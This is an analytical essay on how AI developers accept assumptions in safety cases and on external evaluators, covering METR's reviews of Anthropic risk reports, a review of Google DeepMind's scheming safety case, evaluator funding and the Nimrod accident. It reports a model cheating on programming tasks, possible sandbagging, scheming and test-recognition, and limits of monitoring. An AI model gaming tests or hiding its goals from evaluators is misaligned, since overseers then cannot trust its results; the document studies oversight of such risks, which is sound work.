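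The scientists also had to choose a background assumption. Some held that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, and others that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. The study could not settle this because it had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point increase in cancer. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

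Something similar can happen when a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities. A grader has to decide whether a partly correct answer to a question about weapons counts as useful help. If graders treat all borderline answers as harmless, the model will look safer, and the executives who approve the safety case may never learn that anyone made a choice. An acceptance rule that covers only assumptions written in the final document would miss these decisions.

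Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence to demand but are not themselves evidence, so wanting an assumption to be true is no reason to think it is. She also accepts that values make little practical difference when an error is extremely unlikely, and that scientists need not consider them when an error would affect nothing outside the research.

### Can experts leave the decision to others?

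Jeffrey accepts that decisions depend on values but denies that scientists have to make those decisions. He thinks they should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on it. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, which a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to monkeys. The same probability that the batch is safe might justify using it on the monkeys but not on the children. A scientist who "accepts" the batch as safe therefore cannot give both the right answer, and applying the stricter standard to both would wrongly stop the vet from using it.

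This is a good reason for developers to report how doubtful their assumptions are. If a safety case only concludes that the model is "safe enough", businesses that use the model for different purposes don't get the number they each need.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, and has therefore judged the evidence for that number good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not "accept" hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered the objection one of the most serious against his own view, and admitted that science had no satisfactory theory of how to assign such probabilities.

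*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) offers a version that doesn't require exact probabilities. Scientists can give a range, repeat the analysis under different assumptions, or say only that some outcome is possible. They can also make their findings conditional. For example, a developer's experts might write that the risk stays below the threshold *if* the model improves no faster next year than earlier models did. They can be confident in that statement without being confident that the condition will hold.

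Betz uses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, as a model. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a process that scientists barely understand to a quantity for which they can give a full probability distribution. It recommends how to report each one, so authors who know very little can say so.

In a later book, which Betz quotes, Douglas objects that deciding whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough is itself a value judgement. Betz answers that experts can keep weakening a statement until it is as well established as the fact that coal burns. Some doubt always remains, but he thinks this kind of doubt doesn't matter for decisions.

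Other philosophers disagreed. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" scientific claims. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which advisers must communicate their results. The dispute continues, and Sikorski defended value-free science again in 2024.

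Betz has shown that experts can avoid many value judgements by describing their uncertainty carefully. But a statement weak enough to be certain may be of little use. For example, "the risk might be above the threshold" is true of almost any frontier model. Experts also still have to choose which alternative assumptions to analyse, because time and money limit how many they can cover.

However, the two sides are closer than they seem on who should accept assumptions. Jeffrey and Betz want to keep values out of the experts' reports, but both expect values to guide the decisions based on those reports. If they are right, a developer's experts should estimate how likely an assumption is to fail, and someone with the authority to weigh harms and costs should decide whether to rely on it.

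### When experts dispute the probabilities

That division of labour works best when experts can agree on the probabilities, but they often can't for the assumptions that matter most in a safety case.

In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called such problems "trans-scientific", meaning questions of fact that scientists can state in scientific terms but cannot answer. One of his examples is whether a very low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Establishing this directly with 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice.

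Another example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers calculated it by listing the ways components could fail and combining the failure rates. Such a calculation might give one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg considered these results suspect because nobody could prove that the list of possible failures was complete. Checking the number directly would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

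He also showed how a single safety problem can have a scientific part and a trans-scientific part. Experts agreed that if all the safety rods in a certain type of reactor failed just as its turbine shut down, there would be a catastrophe without further countermeasures. Everyone who had studied the matter thought it extremely unlikely that all the rods would fail at once, but they disagreed on whether it was impossible for practical purposes.

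In a letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, a reader objected that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters for an acceptance rule because researchers may one day be able to check whether a model behaves differently during tests, but are much less likely to be able to measure a one-in-ten-million risk directly.

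Suppose experts asked about the assumption in the table give estimates from 0.05% to 5%. An honest report would include the whole range, as Betz recommends. But at the bottom of the range both people in the example would rely on the assumption, and at the top neither would. So besides valuing the harm, each person has to decide how cautious to be about the experts' disagreement.

One option is the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the action with the least bad worst case. It doesn't require probabilities for the competing hypotheses. Here the worst result of refusing is a wasted $1 billion and the worst result of relying is a loss of at least $100 billion, so following the rule means refusing even if every expert thinks failure is very unlikely. Jeffrey thought the rule too pessimistic as a general policy. He conceded that extreme caution is sometimes right but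 noted that nobody had explained when.

If the experts instead settle on one number from the range, Jeffrey's division of labour does not hold in practice, because they have made much of the decision themselves and whoever chose them has influenced it too.

Whoever writes the acceptance rule could fix some of this by deciding in advance how to treat disagreement. They might require the developer to use the highest estimate from any qualified reviewer, or to add a safeguard whenever the range of estimates crosses the permitted limit. The first option would be simple to apply, but one unusually pessimistic reviewer could block a sound assumption. Either option would make the tradeoff between false alarms and missed dangers explicit and prevent the developer from adjusting it to suit a particular model.

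Weinberg proposed using adversary procedures for trans-scientific questions, such as the hearings at which the United States licensed reactors. Opposing experts argue their case and answer questions before a board, which then decides. He wanted scientists to first settle everything they could by their usual methods. One benefit of a hearing is that it presses experts to admit where their knowledge ends. In a bitter dispute about low-level radiation, he wrote, neither side had been willing to say the question was unresolvable. He also thought the public had a right to take part in such debates.

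Engineers can sometimes make the disputed question less important. By 1972 they could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation that the original US rules allowed, so the argument about the permitted dose mattered much less. Likewise, if an independent safeguard cut the harm in the example a hundredfold, both people could rely on the assumption even if it had a 5% chance of being false.

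### Who defines severe harm?

Estimating the risk of severe harm requires first deciding what counts as severe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its research strategy, defines severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" but deliberately leaves the exact threshold open. A fatal crash of a self-driving car falls below it, because fatal crashes happen regularly, and the permanent destruction of humanity is clearly above it. Shah and colleagues write that deciding where the threshold lies between these extremes is "the purview of society", not of Google DeepMind.

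This is a reasonable view of who ought to decide, and it fits Rudner's argument. A difficulty arose in 2025, when the company's researchers published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) found that the safety case did not define severe harm, so they could not review the claim. They argued that, until society agrees on a definition, Google DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its safety case covers.

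The reviewers therefore chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a single incident. They drew on two public sources. By their account, New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or severely injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A British government scale for security risks defines severe harm as 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or economic losses in the billions of pounds. The invented safety case described earlier used 1,000 or more deaths, so an accident that killed 300 people would be severe under the reviewers' definition but would not count towards that case's risk threshold.

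The definition of severe harm can also determine whether an assumption that a safety case depends on is true. Google DeepMind's researchers assumed that people working under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. It was an accident, and nobody had to evade oversight to cause it. The assumption is therefore false if a loss of $1 billion counts as severe, but it might hold if severe harm means significant harm to humanity as a whole.

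The reviewers' other example has a similar problem. They present a 2012 software error, which cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, as a clear case of severe harm, but the loss is less than half the financial threshold in their own definition.

Leaving the threshold to "society" without naming a body or a procedure means that whoever writes or reviews the safety case ends up choosing it. Google already makes this kind of choice when it decides which risks are acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 edition, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google could have taken a provisional definition from a law or a government scale, stated it in the safety case, and invited others to dispute it.

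### Whose values?

The argument from inductive risk shows that accepting a load-bearing assumption involves values whenever a mistake could hurt people and the evidence leaves real doubt, but it doesn't show whose values should count. Rudner asked scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make. He didn't propose that anyone else make them. A developer could agree with everything he wrote, publish the figures it uses for *H* and *C*, and still decide alone.

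Giving outsiders a role requires a further, political premise. One, from Betz, is that in a democracy collective goals should be set by legitimate institutions and not by a handful of experts. Another is that people who would suffer the harm should have some influence over how much it counts. Neither premise identifies the right body or how much power it should have. A legislature, a regulator, a standards organisation or a panel of affected people could each claim to satisfy one of them, with powers ranging from a right to comment to a veto.

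The argument weakens one defence of developer control, which is that a developer knows its own model best. That knowledge is a good reason to trust the developer's estimate of *p*, provided that someone checks for bias, but a much weaker reason to let the developer decide how many deaths are equivalent to a six-month delay.

Not every assumption needs a debate about values. A reviewer can repeat the calculation with a range of plausible figures for the harm and the loss from refusing. If the answer stays the same across that range and across the experts' estimates, technical staff can apply the rule themselves. If it changes, the developer should send the assumption to whoever has the authority to choose between those figures.

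## What do external evaluators add, and are they independent enough to have a say?

When a developer estimates how likely its own assumptions are to fail, someone with less at stake needs to check the estimate. External evaluators, who test models or review safety cases from outside the company, are the obvious candidates. Most of the public evidence about how well they do this comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025.

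### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible for the company's models as of summer 2025.

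Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and a chat channel shared with its staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also reproduces an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous capability. Another was that it had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, which might teach a model to stop writing them down without giving them up. A third was that Anthropic knew of nothing else a researcher would consider essential.

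METR's checklist required Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR also asked the company to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR could not inspect the training itself, so the checklist made Anthropic responsible for statements about things METR would otherwise have silently assumed.

Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. The amount of pressure matters for any monitoring that relies on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's request led Anthropic to discover that it had been too confident about its own training.

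METR still had to take a good deal on trust. It planned to compare Anthropic's checklist answers with private employee interviews, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was consistent with the answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing effort had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models, although the estimate was material to its assessment. Because METR could not publish the checklist answers, readers don't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

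METR mostly agreed with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The main disagreement was over how Anthropic used the claim. METR thought that Anthropic was also relying on it for simpler matters, such as whether the model could recognise a test, and was therefore overconfident about what its tests had shown. METR also wanted Anthropic to identify the evidence that would change the conclusion if it proved wrong, or, in this report's terms, to mark its load-bearing assumptions.

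An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the issues no longer listed by revising the report or explaining itself. METR agreed with the overall conclusion.

### The review for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR another sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. The company shared five passages withheld from the public and a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepts that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

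METR also had its own evidence that Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. That was probably more than twice as often as its predecessor, though METR did not consider the comparison rigorous. The finding was in some tension with Anthropic's claim that its training had largely succeeded in giving the model an honest character.

METR and Anthropic had two major disagreements. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth how often the model recognised them as tests, or how this affected its behaviour. It also had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities, apart from a small survey of its own employees. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from Anthropic's assessment. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said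 it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic's report listed the key claims that must hold for its conclusions to apply to later models. METR found that the list left out the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. According to METR, the 2025 report had included this claim. An evaluator who reviews successive reports can notice when an assumption is no longer listed. METR kept the objection in its updated review, so Anthropic's revision had not dealt with it.

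METR softened some objections for reasons that readers cannot examine. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks but that staff had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

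After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions because it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version.

### The review of the automated-research section

METR's most critical review came out on May 8, 2026. It covers the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, where the company judged the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research to be very low. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests no longer showed its limits. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools.

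This time METR saw the questions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at one in a million. Respondents also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and in the crucial table they answered questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

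Five of the 16 participants at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March METR accepted that all five had changed their answers, but in the later review it learned that one of them had never directly answered the question.

METR found gaps in the reasoning too. Anthropic had argued that AI could not fully automate research, but this did not rule out AI speeding research up dramatically while people still chose its direction. The company had also assumed, without argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true but had not investigated it deeply, because it lacked expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It also saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees.

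METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating any of the relevant fields during months of public use. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR expected Anthropic to make two small changes to its report, describing the survey result accurately and adding the word "modest" to its account of the question. These changes removed one significant issue and one minor one. They could not fix the weaknesses of the survey itself, because employees had already answered the question.

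An acceptance rule has to distinguish between whether an assumption is true and whether the safety case gives enough reason to believe it. METR judged both, and supplied some of the missing evidence itself. The model had been on the market for months, and no rule required the safety case itself to contain enough evidence for its claim. Such a rule would have required Anthropic to add METR's results or withdraw the claim.

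### A review with little access

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six people reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, each spending about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They relied mostly on the published paper. Google DeepMind clarified the intent of the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft at the end.

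The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method. They first read the safety case separately, so that they wouldn't influence one another, and then examined its scope and logic together. They built their own model of the system, because the paper had none, and made their own list of ways the system could cause severe harm. Two of them searched every step for defeaters, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that a safety case is not good enough to justify deployment. The team tried to show that the system was unsafe in order to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the safety case.

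Google DeepMind's researchers had argued that a model would need exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. The reviewers found weak support for several assumptions behind this argument.

| Assumption | The reviewers' finding |
|---|---|
| People under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm | The paper offers an intuitive analogy, with no formal threat model or worked examples |
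| Basic situational awareness is the minimum needed for severe harm | The cited works show only that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety |
| Poor results on the tests mean the model lacks the ability in real use | Moderate support for the claim about the tests, weak support for the claim about real use |
| The model did not deliberately underperform on the tests | No proof |
| Oversight designed for employees also works for AI systems | A weak analogy, because AI systems work faster and can produce more than people can review |

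Google DeepMind's researchers had listed some defeaters themselves, and called them important, but said that the safety case would hold in the near future. They did not quantify the remaining risks or explain why these were acceptable, and the reviewers concluded that nobody could accept the risks on that basis. In their view, a doubt may remain unresolved only once someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk it leaves.

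This is in effect an acceptance rule proposed by outsiders. If the rule requires a number for every doubt, hardly any safety case for a frontier model could meet it. The reviewers themselves tried to weigh the evidence formally, but declined to publish point estimates because the inputs were too subjective. A more realistic rule would require a written explanation of why each remaining risk is acceptable, which the safety case also lacked.

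The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it only as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They also praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses.

Because they lacked access, they spent time reconstructing hazard analyses and system descriptions that may well exist inside Google. They wrote that with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early on and asked for the missing material. METR's reviewers did get answers to such requests, but only because Anthropic chose to provide them.

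### Reviewing an argument or making one

All of these reviews began with a developer's argument. This is efficient because reviewers can concentrate on the weak steps, but it also leads them to start from the developer's list of dangers. An evaluator who writes an independent argument decides what could go wrong, gathers evidence and reaches a separate conclusion.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI start operating outside their developers' control. METR tested the companies' internal models, reviewed non-public evidence and surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work. According to METR's own summary, reposted by Backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its confidential evidence METR made public but had no editorial control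 over the report.

Evaluators can also test a single assumption. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new ones, according to METR. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same with OpenAI's monitoring. Both companies rely on monitoring to argue that their models are safe. Each exercise took one or two people only a few weeks, so a developer would struggle to claim that testing such an assumption is too much work.

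Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming, proposes a middle option in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Evaluators would verify or falsify the safety claims that developers make. This suits safety cases well, because each assumption the case depends on can become a claim for the evaluator to test. Evaluators would also need the right to add claims, because developers can leave some out, as METR found with Anthropic's list.

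*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a contributor from the campaign group ControlAI, argues against evaluations in general because they shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. This objection is strong when outsiders have to demonstrate a danger before a company will stop. It is weaker against reviews of safety cases, where the developer has to make the argument and the reviewer only has to show that it fails. But in May, METR took on some of that burden for Anthropic by filling the gaps in the company's evidence with its own.

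### How companies respond

An evaluator's findings matter only if somebody acts on them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looks for public signs that companies act on such findings. It covers 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026.

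The researchers extracted 1,120 findings from these reports. They classified 211 as adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers then searched for each company's response, counting only specific and proportionate measures, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

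They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the findings counted in the 86%, either by fixing a problem quietly or by making one change in response to several reports and crediting none of them. But if a company doesn't publish its response, outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed the problem, rejected the finding or forgot about it, and they cannot check any fix. METR's reviews of Anthropic are better documented, because METR recorded which objections the company had resolved. However, most of the recorded changes were to the text of the risk report, not to the model or its safeguards.

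The Belfer Center study recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs, transport and finance. The DeepMind reviewers and METR had some of this access but no right to a response.

### Who chooses, pays and grants access

The developer controls the access that makes a review useful. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access to the company, and named METR as an example. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replied that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would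 disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

METR has not claimed to be an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it never intended to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. So the criticism applies less to METR's work than to anyone who presents it as a substitute for regulation.

Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they evaluate are a separate problem. Two days after Gyges's article, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in the announcement that the money should come from pooled or government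 funds, but that neither existed yet.

On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet. They would allow developers to pay evaluators, as long as payment doesn't depend on the findings and evaluators can trust that an unflattering report won't end their funding. They also want evaluators to have direct access to the company's board and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Many of the signatories work for evaluation organisations, which stand to gain if companies adopt these terms, though that doesn't make the terms wrong.

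Anthropic replied in October with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its own risk assessments. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access"). Anthropic's criteria for evaluators' independence resemble those its policy sets for external reviewers.

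The new terms fix a weakness. For the reviews published in March and May, Anthropic could veto publication, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can only require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, and METR can state publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. But Anthropic still grants access voluntarily and could presumably end it.

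The wider market looks less healthy. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The developers did 68% of these evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some were funded by developers they helped to evaluate. A small number of donors, companies and governments provided most of the money. With so few evaluators and funders, they may share blind spots even if they are all honest.

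METR judged Anthropic's report inadequate and published that verdict when Anthropic could have blocked it. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. This is evidence against the idea that METR writes what Anthropic wants to hear. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews. The risk may have been low each time, but a reviewer who was too close to the company would have reached the same conclusion. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator tells a developer that its model is not safe enough.

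### Immature science

Evaluators work with the same imperfect methods as developers. Neither METR nor Anthropic could measure how much Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested had affected Anthropic's results. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

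This objection is weaker against reviewing an argument than against measuring a risk. A reviewer doesn't need a mature science to notice that a survey's lowest answer is "below 50%", or that promised examples are missing from a paper. Much of what METR and the DeepMind reviewers found was of this kind.

But reviewers make mistakes too, which matters if they have a veto. In an invented example, developers rely on 1,000 assumptions, of which 50 are false. A good reviewer objects to 40 of the false ones and also, wrongly, to 190 of the 950 true ones. Of the 770 assumptions the reviewer accepts, 10 are false, so the share that are false falls from 5% to 1.3%. A compliant reviewer who objects to only 10 of the false ones and none of the true ones would lower it only to 4%.

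The good reviewer raises 230 objections, of which 190 are mistaken. If every objection were final, developers would lose 190 sound assumptions to block 40 bad ones. But an assumption that draws an objection still has about a 17% chance of being false, which is far too high for anything that could cause a catastrophe. The sensible response is to stop relying on the assumption until the developer has answered the objection, and then reassess it.

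In its reviews, METR dropped or downgraded many of its objections once Anthropic supplied more information or better arguments. A veto based on the first draft would have blocked Anthropic over some points it could explain.

### The time a review takes

METR's three reviews took between one and two and a half months.

| Review | First formal access | Publication | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | August 20, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 69 |
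| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage | February 11, 2026 | March 12, 2026 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | March 6, 2026 | May 8, 2026 | 63 |

All three came too late to affect the models' release. Later reviews were also slow. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the situation up to July 15, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary published that month. METR published its reviews of two sections of the report on October 20 and November 5, about 14 and 16 weeks after the July 15 cutoff.

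Some of this delay is avoidable. METR had a draft of the sabotage review ready for Anthropic two weeks after receiving the report on Opus 4.6, and both sides spent much of the remaining time on revisions. An evaluator could also start before the developer has finished its argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, although some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Embedded evaluators could examine the assumptions that the safety case depends on during training, when changing course is easier.

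A faster review may also be shallower. METR accepted Anthropic's account of the staff survey in its one-month review and found the missing answer in the two-month review that followed.

### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft is a warning about giving outsiders a formal role. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The ministry's project team had engaged a separate company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

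Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, investigated the accident for the government. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's project team then classified the risk of a catastrophic fire from a hot-air duct as tolerable. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

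QinetiQ could have stopped this. It worked for the ministry, so it was formally independent of BAE Systems, the manufacturer whose work it was supposed to check. But it never clarified its role, and it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the meeting where the customer was to accept the safety case. It then supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports, which made the safety case look better examined than it was.

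Haddon-Cave traced the failure partly to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. People who already believe the conclusion have little reason to examine the argument. METR also relied on a good record in use when it agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6. It had better grounds than the Nimrod team, because it examined the argument first, said plainly that it was inadequate, and used the record mainly to judge what the model could do. Still, a few months without a disaster provide little evidence about the risk of rare disasters, and people will be more tempted to accept weak arguments with every model that causes no serious harm.

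The Nimrod case suggests that a reviewer's vote or signature means little unless the reviewer has a duty to do the review. METR and the DeepMind reviewers described what they had read, whom they had spoken to and what they could not verify. If QinetiQ had published such an account, it would almost certainly have revealed that it had not read the reports.

### Consultation with a right to an answer

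The record supports consulting external evaluators about every assumption a safety case depends on before the developer decides whether to accept it. Evaluators have corrected a developer's account of its own training, noticed a missing assumption and shown that a survey could not support the conclusion drawn from it. They are not fully independent, but anyone who reads the published reasoning can judge most of these findings without having to trust the evaluator.

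A developer that consults an external evaluator should have to answer each significant objection in writing before treating the assumption as supported. If the two sides still disagreed, the decision would go to the people with authority to accept the risk, with the objection attached. The evaluator could publish its view without the developer's permission, apart from narrow redactions. This would let evaluators delay a decision but not prevent it, and it would address the lack of visible responses that the Belfer Center's researchers found.

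Evaluators have not yet shown enough to justify giving them a vote or a veto. They would need funding and access that a developer cannot withdraw, and a record of being right when they disagree with the developer about whether a model is safe. Licensing might eventually provide some of this.

Evaluators are well suited to checking whether a developer has followed an acceptance rule, since that is close to what METR already does. They can also advise on what evidence a rule should require for each kind of assumption. Their expertise gives them no special right to decide how much harm the public should risk.

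## Should downstream users have a say?

External evaluators can test a model and criticise its safety case, but they rarely see where customers use it. Downstream users are the businesses, public bodies and people that build on, deploy or use a developer's model. They know facts about its use that neither the developer nor an evaluator can easily find out, and a safety case may depend on those facts.

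### What only users can see

A safety case's scope includes assumptions about how people will use the system, as Buhl and colleagues note. For a frontier model, the scope is usually very wide because many people can use the same model in open-ended ways. The developer has to make assumptions about who the users are, what they want from the model, which tools they connect to it and who supervises it.

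Suppose a water company uses a model to adjust the chemicals it adds to drinking water, and the developer's safety case assumes that an engineer approves every change. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see the company's requests and the model's answers, but not whether the engineer reads each proposal before approving it. If the company runs a downloaded copy of the model, the developer may not see the requests or answers either.

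An inability argument avoids some of these assumptions, but it stops working once the model has dangerous capabilities. The safety case then has to rely on safeguards, some of which the customer controls.

### Assumptions of use in cars and trains

Car parts suppliers have a similar problem, because a company that makes a microcontroller may not know which vehicles will contain it. ISO 26262, the carmakers' safety standard, lets the supplier develop it as a "safety element out of context", which is a part developed without knowledge of the final system. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical manufacturers' association, explains how this works for software.

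The supplier guesses what safety requirements the part will have to meet and what conditions its users will provide. It records these guesses in a safety manual as "assumed safety requirements" and "assumptions of use". Its safety case for the part is valid only if these assumptions hold.

The integrator, which builds the part into a larger system, must then verify that the assumed requirements match the real ones and ensure that the assumptions of use are met. If it can't do both, it must add safety measures or choose another part. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chipmaker Microchip, makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption of use.

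Generic parts also tend to contain functions that a particular car doesn't need. ISO 26262 requires the integrator to deal with these, for example by making sure no other software calls them. A general-purpose AI model is an extreme case. The water company can't remove its model's knowledge of hacking, but it can refuse to give the model internet access.

ZVEI warns that integrators can overlook the work a safety manual requires of them. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) described practical difficulties in dividing the work among carmakers, their suppliers and chip companies.

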